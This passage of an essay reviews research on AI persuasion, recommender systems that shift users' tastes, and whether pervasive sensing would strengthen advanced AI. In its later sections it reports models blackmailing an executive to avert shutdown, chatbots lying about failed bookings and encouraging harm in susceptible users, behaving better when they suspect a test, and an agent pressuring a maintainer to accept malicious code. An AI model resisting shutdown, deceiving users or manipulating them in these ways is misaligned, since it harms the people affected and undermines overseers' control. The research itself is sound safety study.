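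The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved only slightly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made it match a debater's message length and speed, with about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly.

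Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in how persuasive they were. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so something else that changed with it may explain part of this relationship.

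They offer several possible reasons why more claims would persuade more, one being that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular listener. If so, being able to make many claims quickly partly replaces knowing the person. A friend who knows that you worry about your mother's care can go straight to that point, while a stranger who can quickly raise 37 points will probably include it.

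Alternatively, people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. This would bring the technique closer to manipulation, because it would rely on a shortcut in people's judgement. Participants were bad at checking what they read. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (r = 0.05).

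The advantage extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence, compared with a chat about something else. The sums were tiny, so the result may not hold for a monthly donation or a vote.

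Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

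### What a long relationship might add

In a single political conversation between strangers, most of AI's persuasive power comes from general skill, and a short profile of the person adds about a twentieth. Unlike the AI in these experiments, a personal assistant may have read years of a user's email, talks to the same person every day, and may gain that person's trust.

Repetition alone could matter a great deal. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect remains after each month, and the effects add up. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at 16.7 points just after each conversation and 6.7 points just before the next. The real figure could be higher, because effects seem to fade more slowly after the first month, or lower, because the second conversation may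 repeat arguments the person has already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

Trust is harder to estimate. People often take advice from a friend that they would ignore from a stranger, and the 2026 paper cites evidence that political text messages can be unusually effective when they come from friends. If users treat an assistant as a friend, the same arguments could influence them more. An assistant that has talked to someone hundreds of times also has information that no form contains, such as which suggestions they accepted, at what time of day and in what mood. Advertisers rarely have this because they seldom see the same person respond to many different approaches.

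To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign users to four versions of an assistant for six months. Two versions would remember earlier conversations and two would not. In each pair, one would argue for a harmless goal that the user had agreed to in general terms, such as taking more exercise, and the other would stay neutral. If arguing added 30 minutes of exercise a week with memory and 22 minutes without it, each compared with the matching neutral version, memory would account for 8 of the 30 minutes, or a little over a quarter of the effect. The neutral versions are necessary because memory might make the assistant more pleasant to use and change people's habits without any persuasion.

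Even this trial would not fully separate the effect of knowledge from that of trust, because people may trust an assistant more when it remembers them. A fifth version could have the same friendly manner and the same number of conversations but no access to the user's email, calendar or location. If it influenced people as much as the version with full access, the relationship would matter more than the data. Companies that run assistants could run this trial with their existing users, but outside researchers would need those companies' cooperation or their own assistant that people wanted to use for half a year.

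## Systems that change the people they predict

A company can predict a person's behaviour more accurately by learning more about the person or by influencing what the person does. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies increasingly influence behaviour because that is the surest way to predict it. She calls this surveillance capitalism, and defines it partly as an economic order in which making goods and services comes second to "a new global architecture of behavioral modification" (Zuboff, 2020).

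In her account, companies record more about people than they need to run their services. She calls this excess "behavioural surplus". Companies use software to turn it into estimates of what people will do, then sell the estimates to other businesses in what she calls "behavioural futures markets". Most of this trade is online advertising. Her clearest example of steering is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around looking for virtual creatures. Shops and restaurants paid the game's maker to place attractions on their premises, at a price based on how many players came.

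Evgeny Morozov argued in 2019 that companies' ordinary pursuit of profit and market share already explains what Zuboff attributes to a new economic logic. Cory Doctorow argued in 2020 that the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly, and that Zuboff believes their own sales pitch about how well they can influence people. The weak results for personality-matched advertising support his doubts about that sales pitch.

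Predictable behaviour is also not always profitable, since advertisers gain nothing from reaching people who would have bought anyway. Zuboff's theory therefore needs evidence that companies can make people more predictable and that doing so earns them more money.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcomes

Computer scientists study a more exact version of this idea under the name performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A prediction is performative if its use changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video app that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. A navigation app that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

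The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made reliable economic forecasts impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can still exist, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Suppose an app announces that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, and the share who then take it is 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because only 32% would then take the bridge, but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

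Machine-learning models make a separate prediction for each person. Perdomo and colleagues therefore judge a model by its average error on the data that exist once it is in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Here θ is the model, D(θ) is the distribution of people's data after the company starts using the model, and Risk is the average error. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed, whichever model the company chooses.

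### Two ways to be right

Suppose a video app has to predict whether a man will watch football or cooking videos. When it shows him both equally, he watches football on 60% of visits, so always predicting football is wrong 40% of the time. Taking into account that he prefers cooking on weekdays might cut the error to 25%. The app could instead fill his screen with football until he watches it on 90% of visits. Always predicting football would then be wrong only 10% of the time, although the app would have no more information about his preferences.

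The following identity separates the two effects, with φ standing for the model the company uses now:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on today's behaviour, which the company can reduce by learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by changing the behaviour. When the app fills the screen with football, the sum is 0.40 + (0.10 − 0.40) = 0.10, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

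A company can steer people without noticing. If the app had filled the man's screen with cooking instead, he might have watched cooking on 80% of visits. If the company then retrained its model on those records, cooking would still be the best guess. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because no other model does better on the data that this one produces. It is not performatively optimal, since filling the screen with football would have cut the error from 20% to 10%, but the company could not learn this from the app's own records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

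*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass demanding calibration tests on outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible error. For example, an app might predict that a man is equally likely to choose football or cooking, and then display them in a way that makes him choose at random. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but his choice would be as hard to predict as possible.

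*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues against treating these effects as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium. It holds that every model in use changes its surroundings, so institutions have to keep supervising it. The mathematics is compatible with this advice, since a model may be stable at a point that nobody wants.

### How far a company can move people

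To steer people, a company needs some power over what they do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define that power as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's data now, z_f(u) is what their data would be under algorithm f, dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. If the most influential algorithm available would make three people watch 15, 0 and 15 more minutes of football a day, P is 10 minutes.

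Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a model fitted to existing data is at most 4LP above the lowest error a company could reach by steering its users, where L is how sensitive the error is to changes in the data and P is the company's performative power. A company with almost no performative power therefore gains almost nothing by trying to steer its users, and should learn their behaviour as well as it can.

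They also show that personalisation increases this power. Suppose three people make videos of 4, 8 and 12 minutes, and each would add up to 3 minutes to get a recommendation. If the platform sets one minimum length for everyone, it can make at most one of them add the full 3 minutes, so the average change is 1 minute. If it knows each person's starting point, it can set separate minimums of 7, 11 and 15 minutes, and all three add 3 minutes, which triples the platform's power.

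Competition has the opposite effect. In the model, two companies offering identical services can each lose all their power, because people choose whichever asks less of them. This assumes that people know the rules and can switch freely, which is unrealistic for a social network that all their friends use. The theory supports both Doctorow's emphasis on monopoly and Zuboff's on personal data, since a dominant company that can treat each person differently has the most power.

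### Measuring the power of a search engine

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much power the order of results gives a search engine. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged results during ordinary searches, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

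The top ordinary result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, and moving it to third place cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the box, advertisements and a drop of one place together removed 66% of the top result's clicks.

The extension had large effects on real people, but it used no information about their tastes. It applied the same swaps to everyone, so its power came from controlling the page. Position was not the only influence on clicks, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

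The experiment could not detect lasting changes in taste, because its analysis assumed that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how the person behaves in the next. The researchers had also contacted the participants personally, but the effect is less likely to be peculiar to this group because the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in the UK for a result that dropped two places.

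A ranking can also change what people write. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) ran competitions in which people had an incentive to get their documents ranked highly. The search engine could push the writers towards particular topics, lengths and search terms by changing how it ranked documents. Readers may then see different material even if their tastes stay the same.

### Russell's argument about clicks

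The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that recommender systems could change what users like as well as what they click on. If a system's reward is the number of clicks over a long period, it can raise that reward by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, so the system might push users towards extremes. This could happen without any understanding of politics or intent to radicalise anyone, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

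Suppose a woman clicks on 30% of the posts in a varied feed. If she were shown only angry political posts, she would click on 20% of the first ten, but then her tastes would change and she would click on 50% of the rest. Over 100 posts, she would click 30 times in the varied feed and 47 times (2 + 45) in the angry one. A system that maximises the chance of the next click would keep showing her the varied feed, but one that maximises total clicks would switch her to the angry one.

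The argument holds only if the posts change her tastes and people with the new tastes click more. The company must also train the system to credit early posts for much later clicks, and the effect must be large enough to detect among everything else that influences her. A system trained only to get the next click could still change her tastes by accident, but its training would not reward accepting fewer clicks now to get more later.

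### Tests on simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a system designed to optimize only for the present would exploit its influence on the future. In one test, an action called "defect" always earned half a point more than "cooperate" in the current round, but lowered the next round's score by a full point. A system that optimized only for the current round should always defect.

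Ordinary training produced that behaviour. The researchers then used population-based training, in which many copies of the system train in parallel and the worst 20% are regularly replaced with copies of the best. Many of the resulting systems learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to sacrifice present reward scored better later and more of them survived. Q-learning, another common method, also failed the test in three of five runs, without any copying. A company could therefore reveal an incentive to influence users by changing its training method, even if the stated goal stayed the same.

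The researchers then built a toy news site. Showing an article always raised a simulated reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the site more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak predictor cannot exploit its influence. The researchers also tried moving the systems between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

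Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested Russell's argument more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see, and made users with particular tastes choose less randomly. They compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for long-run engagement.

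The table gives three scores for what users chose, based on their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the posts had been random. The random feed stands in for having no recommender. Higher scores are better.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
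| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training the recommender for long-term engagement raised engagement by 31%, but judged by their original tastes, users got nothing of value. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also changed users' tastes, though less. Engagement with the penalised version was 30% lower, at 5.28 instead of 7.49. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower, but few companies would accept such a drop voluntarily.

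The two simulations show that recommenders can change people's tastes if people respond as assumed, but not that real recommenders do so. Krueger and colleagues simulated a world in which articles change readers' interests, and Carroll and colleagues chose settings in which a system would gain by changing tastes.

### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can test whether people do respond that way. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and about 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in political polarisation. The result is evidence against a large, quickly reversible effect on opinions, but it is weak evidence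 about changes that had built up over years of using the ranked feed.

Researchers can also run such tests without a platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can score the posts in someone's feed and move chosen ones up or down. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X in 2024, with 1,256 people over ten days. Moving down posts that were hostile to political opponents and democratic norms made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel colder by a similar amount.

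In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one. Switching to the ranked feed moved people's views on some issues in a conservative direction. This change may last, because switching away from the ranked feed did not move people's views back. One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterwards.

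These experiments show that ranking can modestly affect real people's attitudes, at least on some platforms. They did not measure whether people became easier to predict, so Russell's central claim remains untested. To test it, a platform could randomly assign users to a feed trained for immediate clicks or one trained for long-run clicks. After six months, it could show everyone the same random posts for a week and compare how well equally trained models predicted each group's clicks. The random posts are essential because anyone looks predictable when their feed shows only football.

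### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can influence people more flexibly than a feed because it writes its own material. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and at first almost always behaved well.

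Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of earning approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted support for them. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. So small a minority is enough because training favours replies that earn more approval. If susceptible users reward only encouragement and the others reward only good advice, giving everyone good advice earns approval from 98% of users, while tailoring the reply earns it from 100%.

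A model gains from tailoring only if it can tell who is susceptible. In most runs, the user's background description made this easy by implying that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the researchers report that the result did not rely on this wording. If a wrong guess loses as much approval as a right one gains, encouraging a user raises expected approval only when that user is more likely than not to be susceptible. With a base rate of 2% and scores that form bell curves, a model with an AUC of 0.88 could be that confident about only one in 15 susceptible users. Better information about individuals would therefore make this kind of manipulation easier to learn.

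The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference between the trained model and the original.

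Evidence from real chatbots mostly concerns a milder problem, sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases when companies train models on human preferences, and explains how flaws in people's ratings can cause this. Such training may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models before this training, but that a later check on OpenAI's models did not find it there.

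The closest real case to the simulation came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people.

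Flattery can also change what people intend to do. In experiments with 1,604 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that sycophantic AI replies about personal conflicts made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants still rated these replies as better than less flattering ones, so a company that trained its model on such ratings would reinforce the flattery.

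*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' accounts of flattery by chatbots. Some users had noticed it, stopped chatting with the software and kept it for practical tasks. Others describe giving in, and one wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If the people who dislike flattery stop chatting, a larger share of the ratings will come from those who like it. Each round of training would then favour flattery more strongly, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

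## The argument that pervasive sensing strengthens advanced AI

The chatbots in those experiments learned to manipulate people with only a short description of the user and a thumbs-up to earn. An advanced AI system with access to people's phones, homes and messages would have far more to work with. Some people fear that this would make it much more powerful, or much harder to control. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but parts of it appear in several well-known works on the risks of AI, and they fit together like this:

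1. Sensors and software come to record most of what people do.
2. AI systems can reach those records.
3. The records make the systems more capable.
4. Knowing about individuals gives leverage over them.
5. An AI system, and not only the company or government that runs it, could use this leverage against people's interests.

### Where the argument comes from

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* comes closest to making the whole argument. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could probably read all the world's electronic communications, and spoken conversations too "if recording devices can be built or commandeered". He also imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. Both examples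 concern people who misuse AI to gain power. When he describes AI systems taking over for themselves, the equipment he mentions is robots and self-driving cars.

The AI researcher Kaj Sotala comes closer to linking personal data with a system that acts on its own. Sotala (2024), a Polish translation of an earlier book chapter, cites the Facebook Likes studies as a hint of what an AI system skilled at social manipulation might do, and adds that hacking could uncover compromising facts for blackmail. But *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) does not include data about people in its list of where an AI system's power might come from, which includes cheap hardware, machines that design better machines, and people gradually handing over decisions.

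The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six abilities that would help an AI system take control of the world, including social manipulation and hacking. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, an AI skilled at technology research could build surveillance systems. Bostrom thus treats surveillance as a product of advanced AI, whereas the argument above treats it as a cause.

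The claim that records of people make AI systems more capable therefore goes beyond what these authors wrote, and so does the step from household sensors to a system that acts for itself.

The argument links five claims, so it is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. However, the argument doesn't need the claim about capability, because a system can use a fact about someone without becoming more capable. Without that claim, the chance rises to 41%.

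### Can AI systems reach the records?

Sensors are already common, but the record they produce still has gaps. These gaps matter much more to a government trying to monitor everyone than to an AI system trying to gain leverage over one particular engineer, because the engineer's inbox may contain enough information for that.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because the companies that collect the records have little reason to give them to a rival. Except for Google, the companies that train the most advanced AI models make few of the sensors.

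Users can get round this obstacle by connecting an assistant to their accounts. As described earlier, OpenAI's Dots can sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords, and ChatGPT can start a task when an email arrives. Someone who connects an assistant to their mail, calendar, files and smart-home account lets it read across all of them, and the companies involved don't have to agree to share anything. The company that runs the assistant could have many kinds of records about millions of people, whereas a television maker has one kind.

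The data an AI system can reach then depends on what counts as one system. The copy of a model that handles Alice's email normally can't read Bob's, although the software is the same. To pool their information, the copies would need a shared memory or a way to pass messages. Amodei expects the copies of a powerful AI to be able to work together, but a company could still keep each user's data separate.

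Commercial pressure works against such limits, since an assistant without access to the customer database is less useful than a competitor's assistant that has it. Sotala argues that automating a business inherently involves giving AI systems whatever powers they need to run it better, so simple systems may gradually gain more responsibility as people improve them.

Spoken conversation is the largest source of data that nobody collects in full. Amodei notes that the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record everything people say to each other in public places, and that AI could now make sense of the recordings. Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated in 2007, from recordings of university students, that people speak about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, 330 million Americans would produce 5.3 trillion words a day, or about 7 trillion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens,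 processing them with a language model would cost about $700,000 a day. Installing the microphones would cost much more, and so would transcribing the recordings.

A sufficiently capable system might not need anyone's permission to get people's private records. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer in the world, in which case keeping records at separate companies would protect nobody. But a system with that ability could also steal money or shut down infrastructure, so it would have less need for the records.

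### Do the records make models more capable?

Training a model on data can change its abilities, but data it reads while working changes only the information it has for that task. For example, an assistant that reads someone's calendar becomes more useful without getting better at planning.

The strongest argument for training on records of daily life is that developers may run out of other text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers could use it up between 2026 and 2032. By the figures above, Americans would speak that many tokens in about six weeks.

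Most of that speech would teach a model little, because everyday conversation rarely includes proofs or working programs. AI models have recently improved most visibly at mathematics and coding. Amodei attributes the long rise in their abilities to more computing power and more training tasks. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. This requires problems with checkable answers, which developers can produce without recording anyone.

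The record of AI companies and countries suggests that data about people is not the main ingredient of advanced AI. Google and Meta had years of searches, clicks and messages from billions of users but did not pull ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which built leading models without owning a search engine, a social network or a phone system. China has an extensive surveillance system, but Amodei considers the country behind the United States in AI and calls chips the greatest bottleneck. These comparisons are not conclusive, because privacy rules or caution may have kept Google and Meta from training on much of their data, and the data in police databases may never reach AI laboratories.

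Training on behavioural records clearly improves predictions of the same kind of behaviour, as the recommendation systems at Meta and Netflix show. But the gains don't extend far beyond that behaviour. Chiron, a model trained to imitate people's answers, lost most of its lead over general-purpose models outside its training domains.

Robots are the most plausible exception, since they can learn little from text about how hard to grip an egg. But developers have found other sources of training data for robots too. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues described in 2025, learned about the physical world from more than a million hours of internet video. It then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan a robot arm's movements. Cameras on cars and smart glasses could provide much more footage, but its value for training robots wouldn't depend on knowing who was in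 it.

Feedback from surprisingly few people has also changed language models a great deal. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples and ratings from about 40 contractors. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The contractors did this work knowingly and for pay, which is quite different from recording people as they go about their lives.

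Data about individuals may improve AI models' persuasion more than their general intelligence. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion is a natural, profitable and easily trained use of AI models. A company that sees millions of conversations, and which of them ended in a purchase, has the data it needs to train a more persuasive model. On a small scale, the 2025 study of political persuasion made open models more persuasive by using past conversations to choose the replies likely to work best. For general intelligence, there is little evidence that records of individuals have added much to what models gain from text, code and reinforcement learning.

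### What it takes to have leverage over someone

The agent Amodei describes, which would shape all of someone's opinions, would need far stronger effects than anyone has measured. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, personal details accounted for only about a twentieth of an AI system's effect on opinions. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, most of the AI's effect had faded after about ten months. Both studies involved single conversations with strangers. Amodei points to people who fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases suggest that some users are much more open to influence than others, but they don't support his suggestion that a more powerful version could brainwash most people.

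Threats require much less knowledge than persuasion, since they can rest on a single damaging fact. But most people probably don't have a secret serious enough. Suppose one person in 20 would give in to a threat based on something in their records. An AI system that needs one particular manager to cancel its shutdown has a 5% chance that the manager is vulnerable. If any of 20 employees could cancel it, the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to

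1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The system would need all 20 people's records to find the vulnerable one, so broad data collection helps mainly with the search. A company could reduce the danger by requiring two named managers to agree. If their secrets are independent, both would be vulnerable in only one case in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). A threat may fail even against a vulnerable person, who could report it, and the system would then lose whatever trust it had.

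### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether AI models would make such a threat themselves. In *Agentic Misalignment* they gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model had no instructions to use this information.

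The researchers tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These models had never been trained on the executive's emails. They read them once, found the affair and the planned shutdown, and connected the two. The experiment therefore supports the view that access to records can be dangerous even if the records don't make a model more capable. That access also gave the models a reason to act, since without it they would have had neither fact.

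Models could also resist shutdown without making threats. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts models' responses to a shutdown scenario into accepting it, making a professional appeal, deceiving people, reporting someone's misconduct, making veiled threats and committing explicit blackmail. Threatening the person ordering the shutdown, or telling their spouse, requires private facts about that person, while making an appeal or impersonating the chief executive does not. Access to private records therefore gave the models more ways to resist.

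The percentages measure how often the models sent threats, which is good evidence of what the models would attempt but very little evidence of how much leverage they would have had. There was no real executive, so nobody knows how often a person would have given in. A real executive might have called the security team, or guessed that his affair would come out anyway.

The set-up was also contrived. The researchers put the affair, the shutdown and the deadline into a small number of emails and left few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" who made policy. The contrived set-up is a good reason not to read 96% as the rate to expect in an ordinary office, though it doesn't make the results false.

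*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude may also have taken the prompt for the opening of a story and acted as AI characters in fiction tend to. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When a version of the blackmail test asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model made the threat in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 7% of those where it said it was a test. This could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, which would make real use more worrying than the tests suggest.

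### After the training changed

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic had previously done most of its safety training on ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as an email account. The company concluded that this training had left a gap, which the model filled with habits from its original training text.

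The obvious remedy, training Claude on thousands of examples in which it resisted similar temptations, only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15% in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with 3 million tokens as the other method did with 85 million.

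The perfect scores need some caution. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built like the test, so their scores partly reflect that training. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed, still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. The later models didn't train on those scenarios, but they may have recognised the test from months of news coverage of the blackmail story. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

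Recognition can't explain everything, however, because developers had collected the original training text for Sonnet 4 before the blackmail test became public, and the new training still improved its behaviour. The improvement is probably real, but its size outside the test is unknown. Even if a model makes no threats in 100 runs, its true threat rate could be as high as about 3%.

AI models have also misbehaved in ways other than blackmail. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, four case studies in which recent models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI systems and coached whistleblowers.

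### Would an AI system act for itself?

One objection is that making a threat in a fictional office falls far short of escaping human control. The 2026 safety report judged in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reached the same conclusion in August, although it found growing evidence of the separate abilities a system would need. Anthropic likewise says its models aren't yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, but admits its tests can't rule out a model choosing on its own to do something catastrophic.

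Amodei also rejects the claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so training a system on many goals will teach it to seek power. He thinks this relies on a hidden assumption that models single-mindedly pursue one goal, when in practice they pick up a mix of humanlike motives and characters from their training text. He still considers the risk real, because models develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of it could be persistent and destructive.

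*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that, during a cyber test, pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. No one had instructed the agent to do this, and the attempt failed.

Whether an AI system would act against people depends mostly on its training. More sensors wouldn't give it bad motives, but they could give it more opportunities to act on them. A model that misuses private information in one of every 10,000 situations where it could would do so 100 times in a million such situations. Connecting assistants to more inboxes increases the number of these situations, even if the models behave no worse.

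### An operator who uses AI to dominate others

Making AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will act for itself, but can increase the danger that a government or company will use it against people, since that use depends on the AI obeying. The table shows what each version of the argument requires.

| Claim | Operator dominates others | Misaligned system acts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing is pervasive | Needed to control a whole population | Records of a few key people may be enough |
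| AI can reach the records | The operator grants access, by law or by purchase if necessary | Users and employers grant access, or the system breaks in |
| Records make AI more capable | Not needed | Not needed |
| Knowledge gives leverage | Needed, but names and locations go a long way with a police force | Needed unless the system has other sources of power |
| The system turns against people | Not needed | Needed |

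The evidence for the operator version is much stronger. In Xinjiang, the state has used linked records and fairly simple software to detain large numbers of people. Amodei argues that advanced AI would remove a remaining limit, which is that autocrats need people to carry out their orders and some refuse.

He fears, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He runs an AI company that competes with Chinese developers, and admits that he finds it awkward to discuss the risk from his own industry. He acknowledges that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their many users, but thinks they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is more worried about companies. This expert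 imagines people leaving more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI firms, which would increase those firms' influence even if they never set out to seize power.

Amodei considers the objection that people could defend themselves, for example by learning to resist propaganda. He replies that only AI of similar power could match these tools, so the outcome depends on whether several countries have it. Even then, each government could use its AI against its own citizens, who would have none. This reply is more convincing for surveillance than for propaganda, because a person can't opt out of a street camera, but citizens of a free country can use a rival's chatbot. The evidence so far also suggests that a single attempt at persuasion has a small and mostly temporary effect.

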